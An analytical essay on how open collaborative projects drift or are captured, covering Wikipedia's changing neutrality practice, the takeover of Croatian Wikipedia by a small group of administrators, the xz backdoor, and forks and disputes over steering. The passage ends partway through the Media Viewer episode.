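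Wikipedia has procedures of roughly this kind. The editor who closes a formal discussion is supposed to judge the arguments by the policies, not just count votes, so the outcome can go against what most participants wanted. But a group agent in this sense also has to notice when its commitments conflict and respond. Heaberlin and DeDeo found the leading rules drifting apart, with few pages to reconcile them. Wikipedia therefore seems to meet the test in particular disputes, where somebody has to reach a decision, but much less well across the whole encyclopedia.

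The official Linux kernel, by contrast, is fairly consistent because one person can settle conflicts between maintainers, but the project's judgment in those conflicts is his alone. Shaw and Hill call peer production projects "collectivities with goals and boundaries". For Linux, this describes the organisation's stated purpose of producing a working kernel more clearly than any view about where the kernel should go next.

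Editors' ordinary personal reasons could explain why Wikipedia's early rules outlasted most of the people who wrote them, even though this persistence may look like the best evidence for a collective goal. Newcomers who dislike neutrality may leave or never join, and those who stay learn to cite the neutrality page because it wins arguments. To show that the group's goal explains anything beyond these individual choices, a researcher would have to find Wikipedia following a course that most of its current editors reject and that no small group is enforcing. None of these studies asked editors what they wanted.

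## How did Wikipedia move away from what its founders intended?

Neutrality was one of Wikipedia's most prominent rules almost from the start, but editors now apply it in a way that its author, Larry Sanger, rejects. Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales in 2001, wrote the rule so that articles would describe disputes without taking sides. By 2020, articles on homeopathy and many similar subjects stated plainly which side was wrong. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson (2023) argues that this happened largely because editors who lost early disputes left and the winners stayed.

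### Two readings of neutrality

The 2020 wording of the rule required editors to represent all significant views from reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Editors still have to decide which views are significant, which sources are reliable and how much space is proportionate.

Early editors mostly took the rule to mean that they should describe the controversy. An article on homeopathy would report what advocates and critics said, and leave the reader to judge. Even a weak source was acceptable if the article made clear whose opinion it was. The later reading was that an article should follow the weight of expert opinion. If nearly all scientists think that homeopathy doesn't work, the article should say so in Wikipedia's own voice, without attributing it to critics.

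The early reading spares volunteers from judging science, but it can give a few believers as much space as all of medicine. The later reading gives readers a more accurate picture as long as editors pick the right experts. If they pick badly, the mistake spreads to every article that relies on the same sources.

The founders disagreed about whether the neutrality rule should have a fixed meaning. Sanger has condemned the later interpretation of it. Wales said in 2006 that neutrality was "a term of art" and that the community gave it meaning over time.

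### Sixty-three opening sections

To measure the change, Steinsson chose 63 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that people had linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, including climate, abortion, race and history. He read each article's lead, or opening section, as it stood at the end of each year and placed it in one of five categories. Ijaz's *How Conflicts and Population Loss* and Skepchick's blog post *Study* give the dates for "Homeopathy".

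| Category | How the lead treats the fringe view | Wording in "Homeopathy" |
|---|---|---|
| Fringe normalization | As legitimate, with no criticism | None |
| Teach the controversy | As one side of an open dispute | 2001–2006: "controversial system of alternative medicine" |
| False balance | Stresses the critics' evidence, but lets supporters rebut it | 2006–2013: "regarded as pseudoscience" |
| Identification of the fringe view | Says experts overwhelmingly reject it, but gives supporters some space | From 2013: "considered a pseudoscience" |
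| Proactive fringe-busting | States as fact that it is wrong | From 2015: "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience" |

None of the 63 articles became more favorable to the fringe view between 2001 and 2020. Articles created later also tended to start out more critical of it.

Steinsson concludes that Wikipedia went from a dubious source to an increasingly reliable one. Other evidence also suggests this. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) reports that the number of sentences without a citation on English Wikipedia has fallen steadily over the past ten years. Citations to a source typically last only a third as long once editors have judged it unreliable.

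However, the five categories measure how firmly a lead rejects a view, and a firmer rejection is more accurate only if the view is wrong. That is a safe assumption for homeopathy, but less so for some of the political subjects, where people disagree about what counts as fringe.

### The losers leave

Steinsson then used process tracing, following the case step by step to see whether events fit a proposed explanation. He read the talk pages of the 63 articles, along with noticeboards and disciplinary cases, and sorted the editors into two camps. Anti-fringe editors wanted strong sources and plain statements of fact, while pro-fringe editors wanted a wider range of sources and contested claims presented as someone's opinion.

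The anti-fringe camp won important early disputes. In 2005 and 2006, Wikipedia's elected Arbitration Committee ruled on long-running disputes over climate change and pseudoscience. The committee mainly judges behaviour, and it sanctioned people on both sides for edit-warring, but most of those sanctioned were prolific pro-fringe editors. Between 2005 and 2008, a fairly small group of experienced editors, many of them anti-fringe, also wrote guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical sources. These guidelines gave the anti-fringe side better arguments in later disputes, though the editors hadn't written them specifically to settle the earlier ones.

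Each victory made the next one easier. The winners stayed and gained experience, which helps an editor win arguments and become an administrator. They also outnumbered their opponents, which helped because Wikipedia restricts repeated reverting by any one editor. Three editors can take turns undoing a change, while a lone opponent has to make every revert and risks a sanction. As the community rated the reliability of more sources, pro-fringe editors had fewer they could cite.

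Some pro-fringe editors kept fighting until administrators banned them. Others left or edited less, often complaining of bias or saying it was pointless to go on. One editor with 27,000 edits, who had organised a project on conservatism, retired in 2012, returned briefly, and retired again in 2018. Those who adapted might insist, for example, that a *New York Times* story critical of a left-wing politician go into the article as plain fact. This could win them the argument, but it also strengthened the new standard.

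Departures matter because consensus on Wikipedia usually requires about two-thirds of the votes, so a minority can block a change. Suppose that 60 editors want to ban a tabloid as a source and 40 want to keep it. The proposal fails with 60% support. Over the next few years, half of the opponents leave but only a tenth of the supporters do. A new vote passes 54 to 20, with 73% support, even though nobody has changed their mind and fewer people support the ban than before.

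Steinsson thinks something like this happened with the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid. Editors had argued about the reliability of news sources for nearly a decade, but opponents of a ban had always blocked it. By 2017, many of those opponents were gone, and the community voted to stop using the paper as a source for statements of fact. Over the next four years, it did the same with 38 other sources.

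### Did editors leave, or did the world change?

The public alarm about fake news after Donald Trump's election and the Brexit vote came too late to explain a shift that had been under way for more than a decade. Steinsson notes that some editors changed their minds, but many in both camps voted the same way for years. He also doesn't think new editors brought the change with them, because newcomers had to learn the rules from existing editors. Many of the earliest editors on pseudoscience pages were scientists or had advanced degrees.

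To check whether the pattern went beyond the 63 articles, Steinsson looked at votes on how to apply the neutrality rule to fringe topics, and then at what happened to the voters. Editors who had taken the pro-fringe side were more likely than their opponents to have left, cut back or been banned. His argument depends on this difference because most editors eventually stop contributing.

The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023), a review in Wikipedia's own newspaper, points out that Steinsson's camps mix views on pseudoscience with politics. He describes anti-fringe editors as liberal as well as opposed to pseudoscience, and pro-fringe editors as more supportive of conservatism. This makes it hard to tell whether Wikipedia lost believers in homeopathy, conservatives or both. His published data also do not show which editors he put in which camp, so other researchers cannot check this.

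The classification may also be partly circular. One sign that an editor was pro-fringe was voting to defend pro-fringe editors accused of misconduct, and people who do this may be more likely to get into trouble themselves, whatever they think about neutrality. The evidence that one side left at a higher rate is still fairly good, but it is harder to know how much the articles would have changed if those editors had stayed.

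### Newcomers who had done nothing wrong

People who had never taken part in these disputes were leaving too. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia (registered users who made at least five edits a month) peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began a long decline. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) attributes part of the decline to the tools and rules that editors had created to protect quality.

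Editors had good reasons to tighten quality control. Wikipedia grew enormously between 2004 and 2007, and some articles embarrassed it by libeling living people. In 2006 Wales urged editors to care more about quality than quantity. Volunteers wrote programs such as Huggle, which shows suspicious edits one after another and lets the user reject each with a click. With so many people contributing, losing a few good edits seemed acceptable.

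Halfaker and colleagues examined whether newcomers were getting worse or were just being treated worse. They took a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, and raters judged each person's first editing session without seeing the date. The share who were at least trying to help fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006 but then stayed about the same, so a growing share of vandals cannot explain the later decline in editors.

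| Newcomers acting in good faith | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

These percentages come from only about 80 good-faith newcomers in each period, so the reverts affected roughly 5 people in 2006 and 14 in 2007. But the share who stayed did not recover in later years, so the drop was probably not just chance.

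The extra reverts in the first session account for at most a quarter of that drop, unless they also discouraged newcomers who were not reverted. Suppose every newcomer reverted in 2006 left. The 25.6% who stayed would then be 27.3% of the 93.9% who were not reverted. At the same rate, 22.3% of newcomers would have stayed in 2007, when 81.8% were not reverted, but only 11.7% did. In Halfaker and colleagues' statistical model, retention also falls over time even after allowing for reverts and deleted articles.

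Impersonal treatment might explain some of the rest. By 2010, 40% of reverted good-faith newcomers were reverted with a tool, compared with none in 2006. When a reverted newcomer wrote on the article's talk page, users of Huggle, one of these tools, replied only 7% of the time. Editors who reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, down from 67% in 2005. Huggle users mostly deal with suspected vandalism, so a few of the people they ignored may not have deserved a reply.

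Changing the rules also became harder for newcomers. The community accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies and guidelines in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. By 2011, people proposed only 16. Newer editors were especially likely to have their changes to official rules reverted, and they increasingly wrote unofficial essays instead. This fits Steinsson's argument that newcomers adapted to the winners' reading of neutrality instead of bringing a new one.

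In *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (Community Data Science Collective), TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill tested whether the same thing happened on 769 other large wikis hosted by Wikia. They report that Wikipedia's pattern was a "strikingly good" description of the average wiki, though some individual wikis may have done much better. The result makes it less likely that Wikipedia declined only because of its own scandals, or because its volunteers were running out of topics to write about.

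The Signpost (2020) describes similar declines in contributors to most of the largest language editions, even as readership rose. Steinsson reports nearly 140,000 active editors in May 2021, but he does not say whether they all made at least five edits a month, so the figure cannot be compared with the 2007 peak to show a recovery.

Wikipedia's articles on fringe subjects therefore became more reliable while its community shrank. A small group of experienced editors can keep nonsense out of existing articles, but they have a harder time writing about the many subjects that only the missing newcomers knew about.

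### Did the politics move too?

Steinsson writes that Wikipedia's newer style has led people to see it as leaning liberal in American politics. But in *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, Greenstein and Zhu measured its political slant over its first decade and found that it moved from the left towards the centre.

They used 1,000 phrases that Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress had used at different rates in 2005, and checked which party's phrases appeared in about 70,000 articles related to American politics. On their scale, zero is neutral and negative numbers lean Democratic. The average was −0.53 in 2002, −0.18 in 2003 and −0.07 in 2010. (It was close to zero in 2001, but there was very little text to measure.)

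Most of this change came from new articles. Articles from 2002 still averaged −0.29 after eight years of editing, and only 27 of the 70,000 went from one extreme to the other. New articles can shift the average even if nobody edits the old ones. In a hypothetical case where 100 old articles have a slant of −0.50 and editors add 900 new ones at −0.05, the average moves to about −0.10, which is almost neutral, but the old articles are as slanted as before.

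About 60% of the articles contained none of the phrases, so they had no measurable slant. Greenstein said in Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* that later work suggested such articles were probably neutral. The phrase list is also from 2005, and a phrase that sounded partisan then may not have sounded partisan in 2002 or 2010.

In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), Greenstein and Zhu compared 3,918 Wikipedia articles from June 2012 with articles on the same subjects in Encyclopædia Britannica, which experts write. Wikipedia leaned more towards the Democrats and was more biased overall, but the difference was negligible for substantially revised articles. This seems to conflict with their earlier finding that revision changed little. Perhaps most articles never get enough revision to make much difference, or perhaps heavily revised articles were different from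 the start.

The Signpost's reviewer noticed the tension between Steinsson's results and those of Greenstein and Zhu, but both could be right. Greenstein and Zhu's phrase counts end in January 2011, six years before the vote on the *Daily Mail*. They also cover subjects from mayors to tax policy, while Steinsson chose 63 subjects connected to fringe views. And an article's lead can go from "some say" to "is a pseudoscience" without using any phrase typical of either party.

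More recent evidence suggests that the movement towards the centre may not have lasted. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites research that found mostly left-leaning framing in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the AI-generated encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025. Grokipedia was somewhat further to the right. Because that research judged how articles framed their subjects instead of counting phrases from Congress, it cannot show whether Wikipedia moved left after 2011 or whether the older method missed a slant that was there all along. Researchers could find out by applying one method to versions of the same articles from every year.

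### Drift or learning?

Drift here means a lasting move away from what the founders intended, for better or worse, so a project can drift and learn at the same time. Wikipedia learned if its editors changed a practice because they had evidence that it worked badly. They seem to have done this when they tightened the rules on living people after cases of libel, and when they raised the standard for medical sources because bad information could harm readers.

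Steinsson's mechanism is different because it would work equally well for a camp that was wrong. The side that wins early gains experience and numbers, the other side leaves, and the winners' interpretation of the rules comes to seem obvious. The Croatian edition had the same core rules, but its articles ended up lending credence to false history. Steinsson suggests that a similar process may have strengthened Trump's supporters in the Republican Party and illiberal governments in Europe. The improvement in English Wikipedia therefore depended partly on which camp won the early disputes.

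All of the articles that changed moved in the same direction, but Steinsson chose subjects that already had a fringe reputation, so editors who were learning to follow the evidence would have produced much the same pattern. A better test would use subjects on which expert opinion later reversed. If editors had learned to follow the evidence, articles would change soon after the experts did, even when this embarrassed the camp that had won. If they were mainly defending that camp's position, the articles would lag behind, and editors would tend to revert people who pointed out the new evidence.

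### Could anyone have noticed?

Many people noticed parts of the change. Retired pro-fringe editors complained on their talk pages, and Sanger has criticised Wikipedia for more than a decade. But people who lose arguments complain whether the winners are right or wrong, so no one could tell from the complaints alone what kind of change was happening.

Sanger's complaints have also changed. According to the technology writer Molly White, he left about a year after Wikipedia began, and at first objected that it did not restrict editing to experts. He now objects mainly to left-wing bias. The later reading of neutrality did give experts more influence, though as sources rather than editors. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* reported that editors had banned Sanger indefinitely for calling on his followers to influence an internal discussion.

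The change was easy for everyone else to miss. The lead of the "Homeopathy" article took 14 years to move from "controversial" to "is a pseudoscience", and in any one dispute, editors argued only about how to apply a rule that everyone accepted. The edits were public, but nobody compared the leads year by year.

The fall in editor numbers was more obvious, and researchers were writing about the slowdown by 2009. Halfaker and colleagues did not show until 2012 that good-faith newcomers were leaving at a higher rate, because people first had to read the work of about 2,000 newcomers. Wikipedia's editors could have run a small version of the same check every year. They could also have had raters judge a fixed set of leads without seeing the dates, and looked up how many people on each side of a major vote were still editing a year later. These checks would have shown that one side was disappearing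 while it still had enough votes to block a change, though not which reading of neutrality was right.

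## How can a small group take over a project, and what prevents it?

On English Wikipedia, the losing side in the disputes over neutrality mostly gave up after years of public argument. A small group of administrators on the Croatian edition instead drove their opponents out. They controlled the edition from at least 2011 to 2020 and used it to spread the views of the Croatian far right.

### What the administrators changed

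The Ustaše, a fascist movement, ruled a Nazi puppet state in Croatia from 1941 to 1945. They murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents, many of them at the Jasenovac concentration camp. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) reports that the English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias all described Jasenovac as a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, Croatian Wikipedia's article called it a "collection and labor camp". The article also gave equal weight to historians' estimates of the number of victims and to much lower figures from people known for denying the crimes.

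The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* reports that Croatian Wikipedia also claimed that Hitler attacked Poland after Poles had committed genocide against Germans, and that the European Union had tricked Croatians into joining.

Most Croatian Wikipedia articles had nothing to do with these subjects. In a 2011 comparison by Kubelka and Šoštarić, expert reviewers judged 91% of a sample of 250 articles to be neutral, against 98% for the national encyclopedia. Someone who looked up a chemical element or a football club would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

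### How they kept control

On most large Wikipedia editions, other people can overrule administrators or remove them from office. The Croatian group took over the positions that held these powers.

Croatian Wikipedia's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of the new group's leaders was practically the only active "bureaucrat", a Wikipedia user who can appoint and remove administrators. Another leader built a personal following, set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, and appointed friends as administrators.

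This second leader also installed two "checkusers", who can see the internet addresses behind accounts and would normally catch anyone using several accounts at once. A steward, one of the volunteers with powers across all editions, told Kharazian and colleagues that one of these checkusers later fabricated data to try to clear the leader of abuse.

Much of what the group did could pass for routine enforcement, especially to outsiders who couldn't read Croatian. One editor who wrote about LGBT subjects said that administrators watched for edits on those subjects and repeatedly deleted them over points of language or style. Another said that an administrator cited a rule against hate speech to block someone who had pointed out the edition's far-right bias.

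The group also used sockpuppets, accounts that one person runs while pretending to be several people, to influence elections. Kubura, its best-known member, had about eighty. Croatian Wikipedia had only about 180 active editors a month, so a few fake voters could decide an election. Suppose 30 real editors vote on whether to remove an administrator by simple majority, and 20 of them vote for removal. Eleven fake votes would save the administrator, 21 to 20. An editor who suspected this would have had to ask a checkuser to investigate.

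### Why it took so long to stop them

Editors had been complaining about the administrators since about 2007. In September 2013 the Croatian newspaper *Jutarnji list* put the story on its front page, and two days later the education minister advised students to use other sources, such as English Wikipedia.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, rarely intervenes in how an edition governs itself. When an edition cannot settle a complaint, it usually goes to a public discussion on Meta, a site where volunteers from all editions handle shared business. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) reports that an outside expert commissioned by the Foundation found that this process had clearly failed and that there was no adequate alternative. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique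 risks", particularly those of having separate editions for closely related languages.

The group lost control after volunteers investigated its fake accounts. In November 2020, a discussion on Meta ended with Kubura banned from all Wikimedia projects, and other members lost their powers or were already out. Smallbones makes clear that the ban came out of the volunteers' discussion, although The Record credits the Foundation. The Foundation's expert only started work in February 2021. Outsiders may have found fake accounts easier to act on than biased articles because they could judge the evidence without knowing Croatian or the history of the Ustaše.

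### Why did the neighbouring editions escape?

The expert's report blamed the capture partly on editors' decision in 2002 and 2003 to start separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions of Wikipedia. Speakers of these languages can understand each other, and the new editions were started alongside a Serbo-Croatian one that had served them all. The report argued that people then sorted themselves by political viewpoint, which left each edition short of editors who would object to a nationalist account. But of the three national editions, only the Croatian one was taken over.

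Kharazian and colleagues conducted 15 interviews between April and October 2022 to find an explanation. Five interviewees mainly edited the Croatian Wikipedia and four mainly edited the Serbian one. The others had broader knowledge of Wikipedia, for example as stewards or Foundation staff. The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the data instead of testing one chosen beforehand. They labelled the transcripts line by line, grouped the labels into themes, and moved back and forth between new interviews and the emerging explanation.

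They concluded that three conditions together had made capture possible. Croatian Wikipedia was worth capturing, outsiders had difficulty gaining office in its early years, and it relied on personal relationships instead of formal rules. The table compares the four editions, with monthly averages since 2016.

| Edition | Active editors | Devices used by readers | Value to nationalists | Early access to office | Formal limits on administrators |
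|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian (captured) | 181 | 4 million | High | Narrow | Few |
| Serbian | 318 | 4 million | High | Wide | Extensive |
| Bosnian | 44 | 1 million | Lower | Not compared | Not compared |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | 2 million | Lower | Not compared | Not compared |

The Bosnian edition had a small audience because the language has only about two million speakers. The Serbo-Croatian edition had few readers partly because search engines favour the national editions, and one editor called it "invisible" to most Croatians. It also had little appeal for nationalists, since many of its editors had joined to escape disputes on the other three editions. Only the Serbian edition was as tempting a target as the Croatian one.

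### Open offices and limits on power

In Serbian Wikipedia's early years, one of its founders made anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This produced a politically mixed leadership, which one editor estimated was split about 50–50 between liberals and right-wingers. If an administrator blocked someone unfairly, another one probably disagreed and could reverse it. An editor said that the only thing administrators on the Croatian edition feared was "that another admin will step in", and the group there removed that risk by choosing only friends as administrators.

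Open access also helps a project keep enough people to check edits. Many Croatian editors stopped contributing because the atmosphere was so hostile, and some moved to the Serbo-Croatian edition. This left fewer people to resist, as also happened on English Wikipedia when the losing side departed.

A patient group of nationalists could have earned the same powers in two months under the founder's approach. Formal limits reduce this risk. Serbian Wikipedia's rules set out when an administrator may block someone and how the community can remove an administrator who abuses the role. Voters in these elections need an account that has been active for at least three months and a certain number of recent edits, so each fake voter takes more work to create.

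In June 2021, Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators still gave no procedure for removing them. It described the job in general terms, listed current and former administrators, and quoted Jimmy Wales warning against treating administrators as all-powerful. The edition also had no blocking policy. It did have rules against hate speech and abusive accounts, which administrators used to silence critics. A project can therefore have many rules and still lack the ones that protect ordinary editors.

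The two defences depend on each other. A vote to remove an administrator offers no protection if the administrator's friends decide which voters are genuine, and a politically mixed leadership may not last if nothing prevents one faction from expelling the other.

Several interviewees also mentioned Wikimedia Serbia, a local non-profit that runs education and outreach. Such groups do not usually decide what articles say, but they bring in people from outside and make it more likely that someone elsewhere in the movement will notice a takeover.

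### How far can four editions support a causal claim?

The evidence that wide access to office and extensive rules protect a project comes almost entirely from comparing the Serbian edition, which had both, with the Croatian edition, which had neither. The comparison therefore cannot show which defence mattered more or whether one would have been enough. Kharazian and colleagues attribute the escape of the other two editions, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian, to their low value as targets, but they did not recruit anyone primarily as an editor of either. Their model predicts a moderate risk of capture for a valuable project with only one of the defences, but none of the four editions fits that description.

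The Serbian edition also had more potential editors from the start, because Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian about 4.9 million. Chance may have played a part too. If the founders of Croatian Wikipedia had stayed for another five years, or if one ambitious administrator had never joined, its weak rules might never have mattered.

Some of the missing rules may have resulted from the capture. The group had good reason not to write a procedure for removing its own members, so a page from June 2021 is weak evidence of what made the takeover possible 15 years earlier. Several interviewees who were there in the early years described the difference, but they were recalling it long after they knew the outcome. Researchers could check these recollections by comparing the 2005 versions of both editions' rule pages, which should be fairly easy to find in the revision histories.

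The interviews also leave out two former Croatian administrators who reportedly played key roles in the takeover, because they did not respond to interview requests. None of the three researchers spoke the languages fluently, so they interviewed people in English and used machine translation to read discussions about governance.

Some people dispute that the Serbian edition avoided a takeover. The Signpost (2026) notes that the Foundation's 2021 report found it susceptible to nationalist bias and historical revisionism too. One reader of The Signpost's review of the interview study called the idea that Serbian Wikipedia had avoided a similar fate "hysterical". Kharazian and colleagues accept that all four editions contained nationalist bias, but claim that one group took control of making decisions, settling disputes and holding administrators to account only in the Croatian edition. An early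 Serbian article on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, for example, played down the killings, but editors then fought an edit war over it, which was possible because neither side could silence the other.

Serbian Wikipedia's openness may not have lasted. The Signpost counts just 10 active administrators for more than 704,000 articles. A loss of openness would fit Shaw and Hill's finding that wikis become less likely to appoint new administrators as they grow.

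In their review *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, Bri and Bayer object that the theory rests on a single case of capture. They point to Chinese Wikipedia, which kept speakers from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere in one edition. It converts automatically between Chinese scripts and has a policy against writing from one region's viewpoint. They wonder whether similar measures could have kept Croats and Serbs working together. But a shared edition isn't a complete defence, since the Foundation banned several Chinese Wikipedia administrators in 2021 over what it called "infiltration concerns".

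The comparison therefore makes a plausible case that closed offices and unchecked administrators helped the Croatian group, but it can't show how much they raised the risk. In a larger study, researchers could rate the early rules and appointments of many of Wikipedia's 300 or so editions, without knowing which ones later had trouble, and then check whether the ratings predicted the trouble. The study could include other cases such as the Azerbaijani edition, where editors have complained of abusive blocks, fake accounts and decisions made in private chats.

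### A backdoor in xz

Software maintainers can abuse their position too. A contributor to xz, a set of file-compression tools that many Linux systems include, earned trust through years of useful patches and became a maintainer. The new maintainer then added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. It was discovered in March 2024.

It targeted the ssh server, which lets people log in to a computer remotely. On some Linux systems, this server loads liblzma, the compression library that comes with xz, so an attacker could tamper with ssh without sending a patch to its maintainers.

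The malicious code was in versions 5.6.0, from late February 2024, and 5.6.1, from 9 March. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), most of it was in two compressed files in the public repository, disguised as test files. This was a good hiding place because a compression program needs compressed files for its tests and nobody can read them like ordinary code.

Another piece was only in the release files, the packaged copies that Linux distributions download to build the program. Someone who read the repository would have seen nothing wrong. Carefully comparing the repository with the release files could have exposed the extra piece, but release files often contain automatically generated scripts that the repository lacks, so a difference would not necessarily have looked suspicious.

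Maintainers sign their releases with a cryptographic key to prove that nobody else has altered them. A signature doesn't help when the maintainer is the attacker. Anthony Liguori, who wrote to the security mailing list where the news broke, pointed out that the attacker clearly had access to the key.

Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor because it made his computer slower. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that ssh logins on a development version of Debian were using far too much processing power. A tool that checks how programs use memory was also reporting errors. He first suspected Debian's own package, but traced the problem to xz itself and published his findings on 29 March. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* notes that he was not a security analyst.

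After seeing some of the error reports, the attacker had adjusted the malicious code and discussed these "fixes" openly on several mailing lists, so Freund thought it unlikely that someone had merely broken into the maintainer's computer. By then, the affected versions had reached mainly very new Linux distributions and those that update continuously, Linux Compatible reported. In another message to the list, Ivan Delalande hoped that developers would recheck recent Linux kernel patches involving the same person, since trust earned in one project can carry over to another.

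### A public record needs someone who can act on it

The Croatian group controlled its Wikipedia edition for about a decade, while the tampered versions of xz were available for about five weeks, so xz is better described as an infiltration than as a lasting capture. In both cases, control came from the right to accept or undo changes. The Croatian administrators could remove other people's work and block anyone who restored it, and the xz maintainer could publish a release that others would install without reading every line.

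The xz case also complicates the argument for open access to office. The attacker gained responsibility by doing useful work for a long time, which is how people are supposed to earn it in an open project. People with the same powers protect a project by watching one another. A new administrator on the Serbian Wikipedia joined a large and argumentative group whose members could reverse each other's decisions. A small software project may have only one or two maintainers, so each new one gets much of the power and very little supervision.

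Public records did not protect either project. In xz, the record was incomplete, the suspicious part was unreadable, and the first clue came from running the program. On Croatian Wikipedia, anyone could compare old and new versions of the Jasenovac article, and critics pointed out the bias for years, but the local officials who could hear their complaints were often the subject of them.

Freund had no official role in xz either. But he had evidence that other programmers could test, and he could post it to a mailing list that the attacker didn't control. His readers included the people who choose which version of xz a Linux distribution installs, and those people could protect their users without the maintainer's permission. The Croatian critics needed volunteers or staff from outside their edition to act, which happened only after the evidence about fake accounts came out.

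Recovery was also much harder for Croatian Wikipedia than for xz. Linux distributions could go back to a version of xz from before 5.6.0, although Liguori warned that someone with the signing key could have altered older files too. Croatian Wikipedia had no such version to return to, because the group's changes were mixed in with a decade of other people's work. In 2022, one of the new administrators was still spending so much time fighting vandalism that little was left for developing rules. At the end of October 2022, the policy on when administrators may block people was still a proposal.

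## Why do these projects resist steering, and what moves them?

### The rewrite that everyone wanted

A project can stay on its old course even when its members agree to change it. In *Collaboration through superposition*, Howison and Crowston report that the volunteers behind BibDesk, a reference manager, largely agreed that it needed a rewrite. The program depended heavily on BibTeX, a file format for people who write in the LaTeX typesetting system, and users kept asking for a version that worked with other writing software. Version 2.0 would store references in a different format and keep BibTeX only as one export option. Tidier code would also make it easier for newcomers to contribute. The founder started version 2.0 privately and later moved it into the project's public repository. The developers decided by consensus to stop adding features to version 1.0 in the meantime.

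The freeze didn't last. Howison got 2.0 to run several times, but it did so much less than 1.0 that no developer could use it for daily work. Improving 1.0 gave a programmer a better program straight away, while the same effort on 2.0 would only be useful weeks or months later, and only if other people finished their parts. Everyone except the founder mostly went back to 1.0, with little tension and without formally ending the freeze. In June 2010 the current version was 1.5.2.

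By then they had built most of the features planned for 2.0 on top of the old code, including much better groups, flexible templates and the ability to attach several files to a reference. But BibDesk still had its old architecture and still stored everything in BibTeX, which the rewrite was supposed to replace. Superposition, the habit of adding small, immediately useful layers, worked for the new features but not for a change that would leave the program worse until somebody finished it.

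Each improvement to 1.0 also gave 2.0 more to catch up with. Suppose that 1.0 has 100 features, and 2.0 starts with none and gains five a month. If everybody respects the freeze, 2.0 catches up in 20 months. If 1.0 gains two features a month, it takes 33 months, and if 1.0 gains five, 2.0 never catches up. The freeze could work only if nearly everyone kept to it, and nobody could stop a volunteer from fixing a program they used every day.

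### Leaving with the encyclopedia

Wikipedia's founders met open opposition when they considered advertising. In early 2002 the site still had a .com address, and Jimmy Wales's company Bomis owned the servers and paid Larry Sanger to run the project. Sanger mentioned that Bomis "might well start selling ads on Wikipedia" within a few months, partly to pay for his work. Edgar Enyedy, one of the 20 to 25 people who edited the Spanish edition every day, wished Sanger good luck with his "wikiPAIDia" and left. Most of the other regular editors followed.

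Enyedy lists other complaints in the interview *‘Good luck with your WikiPAIDia’* (Enyedy and Tkacz, 2011). He wanted a .org address, a non-profit foundation and current software for every language, and he objected to treating the Spanish edition as a translation of the English one. The licence allowed anyone to copy the articles, but the downloadable database was out of date. Enyedy spent about a week getting the wiki software to run on a spare computer. The University of Seville then provided hosting, and the editors copied their articles by hand, one at a time.

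After a month, their Enciclopedia Libre had twice as many pages as Spanish Wikipedia, and after six months it had about six times as many, according to Steinsson's *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms*. Wales then promised not to run advertising and moved Wikipedia to a .org address.

The fork probably wasn't the only reason Wales ruled out advertising. The Signpost also mentions the collapse of the dot-com bubble, which must have made a business based on advertising less attractive. Enyedy says that Wikipedia learned from the fork "what to do and what not to do", but he is describing the success of his own revolt. Still, Wales refused to rule out advertising until after the editors had left.

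Enciclopedia Libre did not remain a serious rival. New contributors usually found Wikipedia first, and within about two years the Spanish Wikipedia was larger than the fork. By 2011 it had almost 700,000 articles, while the fork had about 45,000. Enyedy wasn't disappointed, because he regarded the fork as "merely a form of pressure".

Steinsson argues that such threats work best when a site is young. In 2002, a few dozen people were nearly the entire workforce of Spanish Wikipedia. Later, a dissatisfied editor would have to persuade thousands of others to move, and those who left would lose most of their readers. When conservative critics started two rival encyclopedias in 2006, including Conservapedia, Wikipedia made no concessions. The critics were mostly new editors with little influence, and few established editors joined them.

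However, early users can win powers that last after a project has grown. In 2010 Wales deleted sexual images from Wikimedia's sites without waiting for the community to discuss them. In a vote, about 75% of participants wanted to remove his powers. Several prominent editors threatened to leave, and he gave up nearly all his remaining authority. Wikipedia was already huge, but these editors had standing in the community and could organise through its procedures.

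### A page that only staff could edit

In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation introduced Media Viewer, which opens a picture in a large overlay when it is clicked. Anyone with an account could turn it off. In a poll on German Wikipedia, 72.5% of voters wanted it off by default (Thoma, *MediaViewer and Superprotect*). When the Foundation declined, an administrator called DaB. disabled the feature by editing a page of code that runs for every visitor. Others, including a Foundation employee, turned it back on, and DaB. disabled it again.

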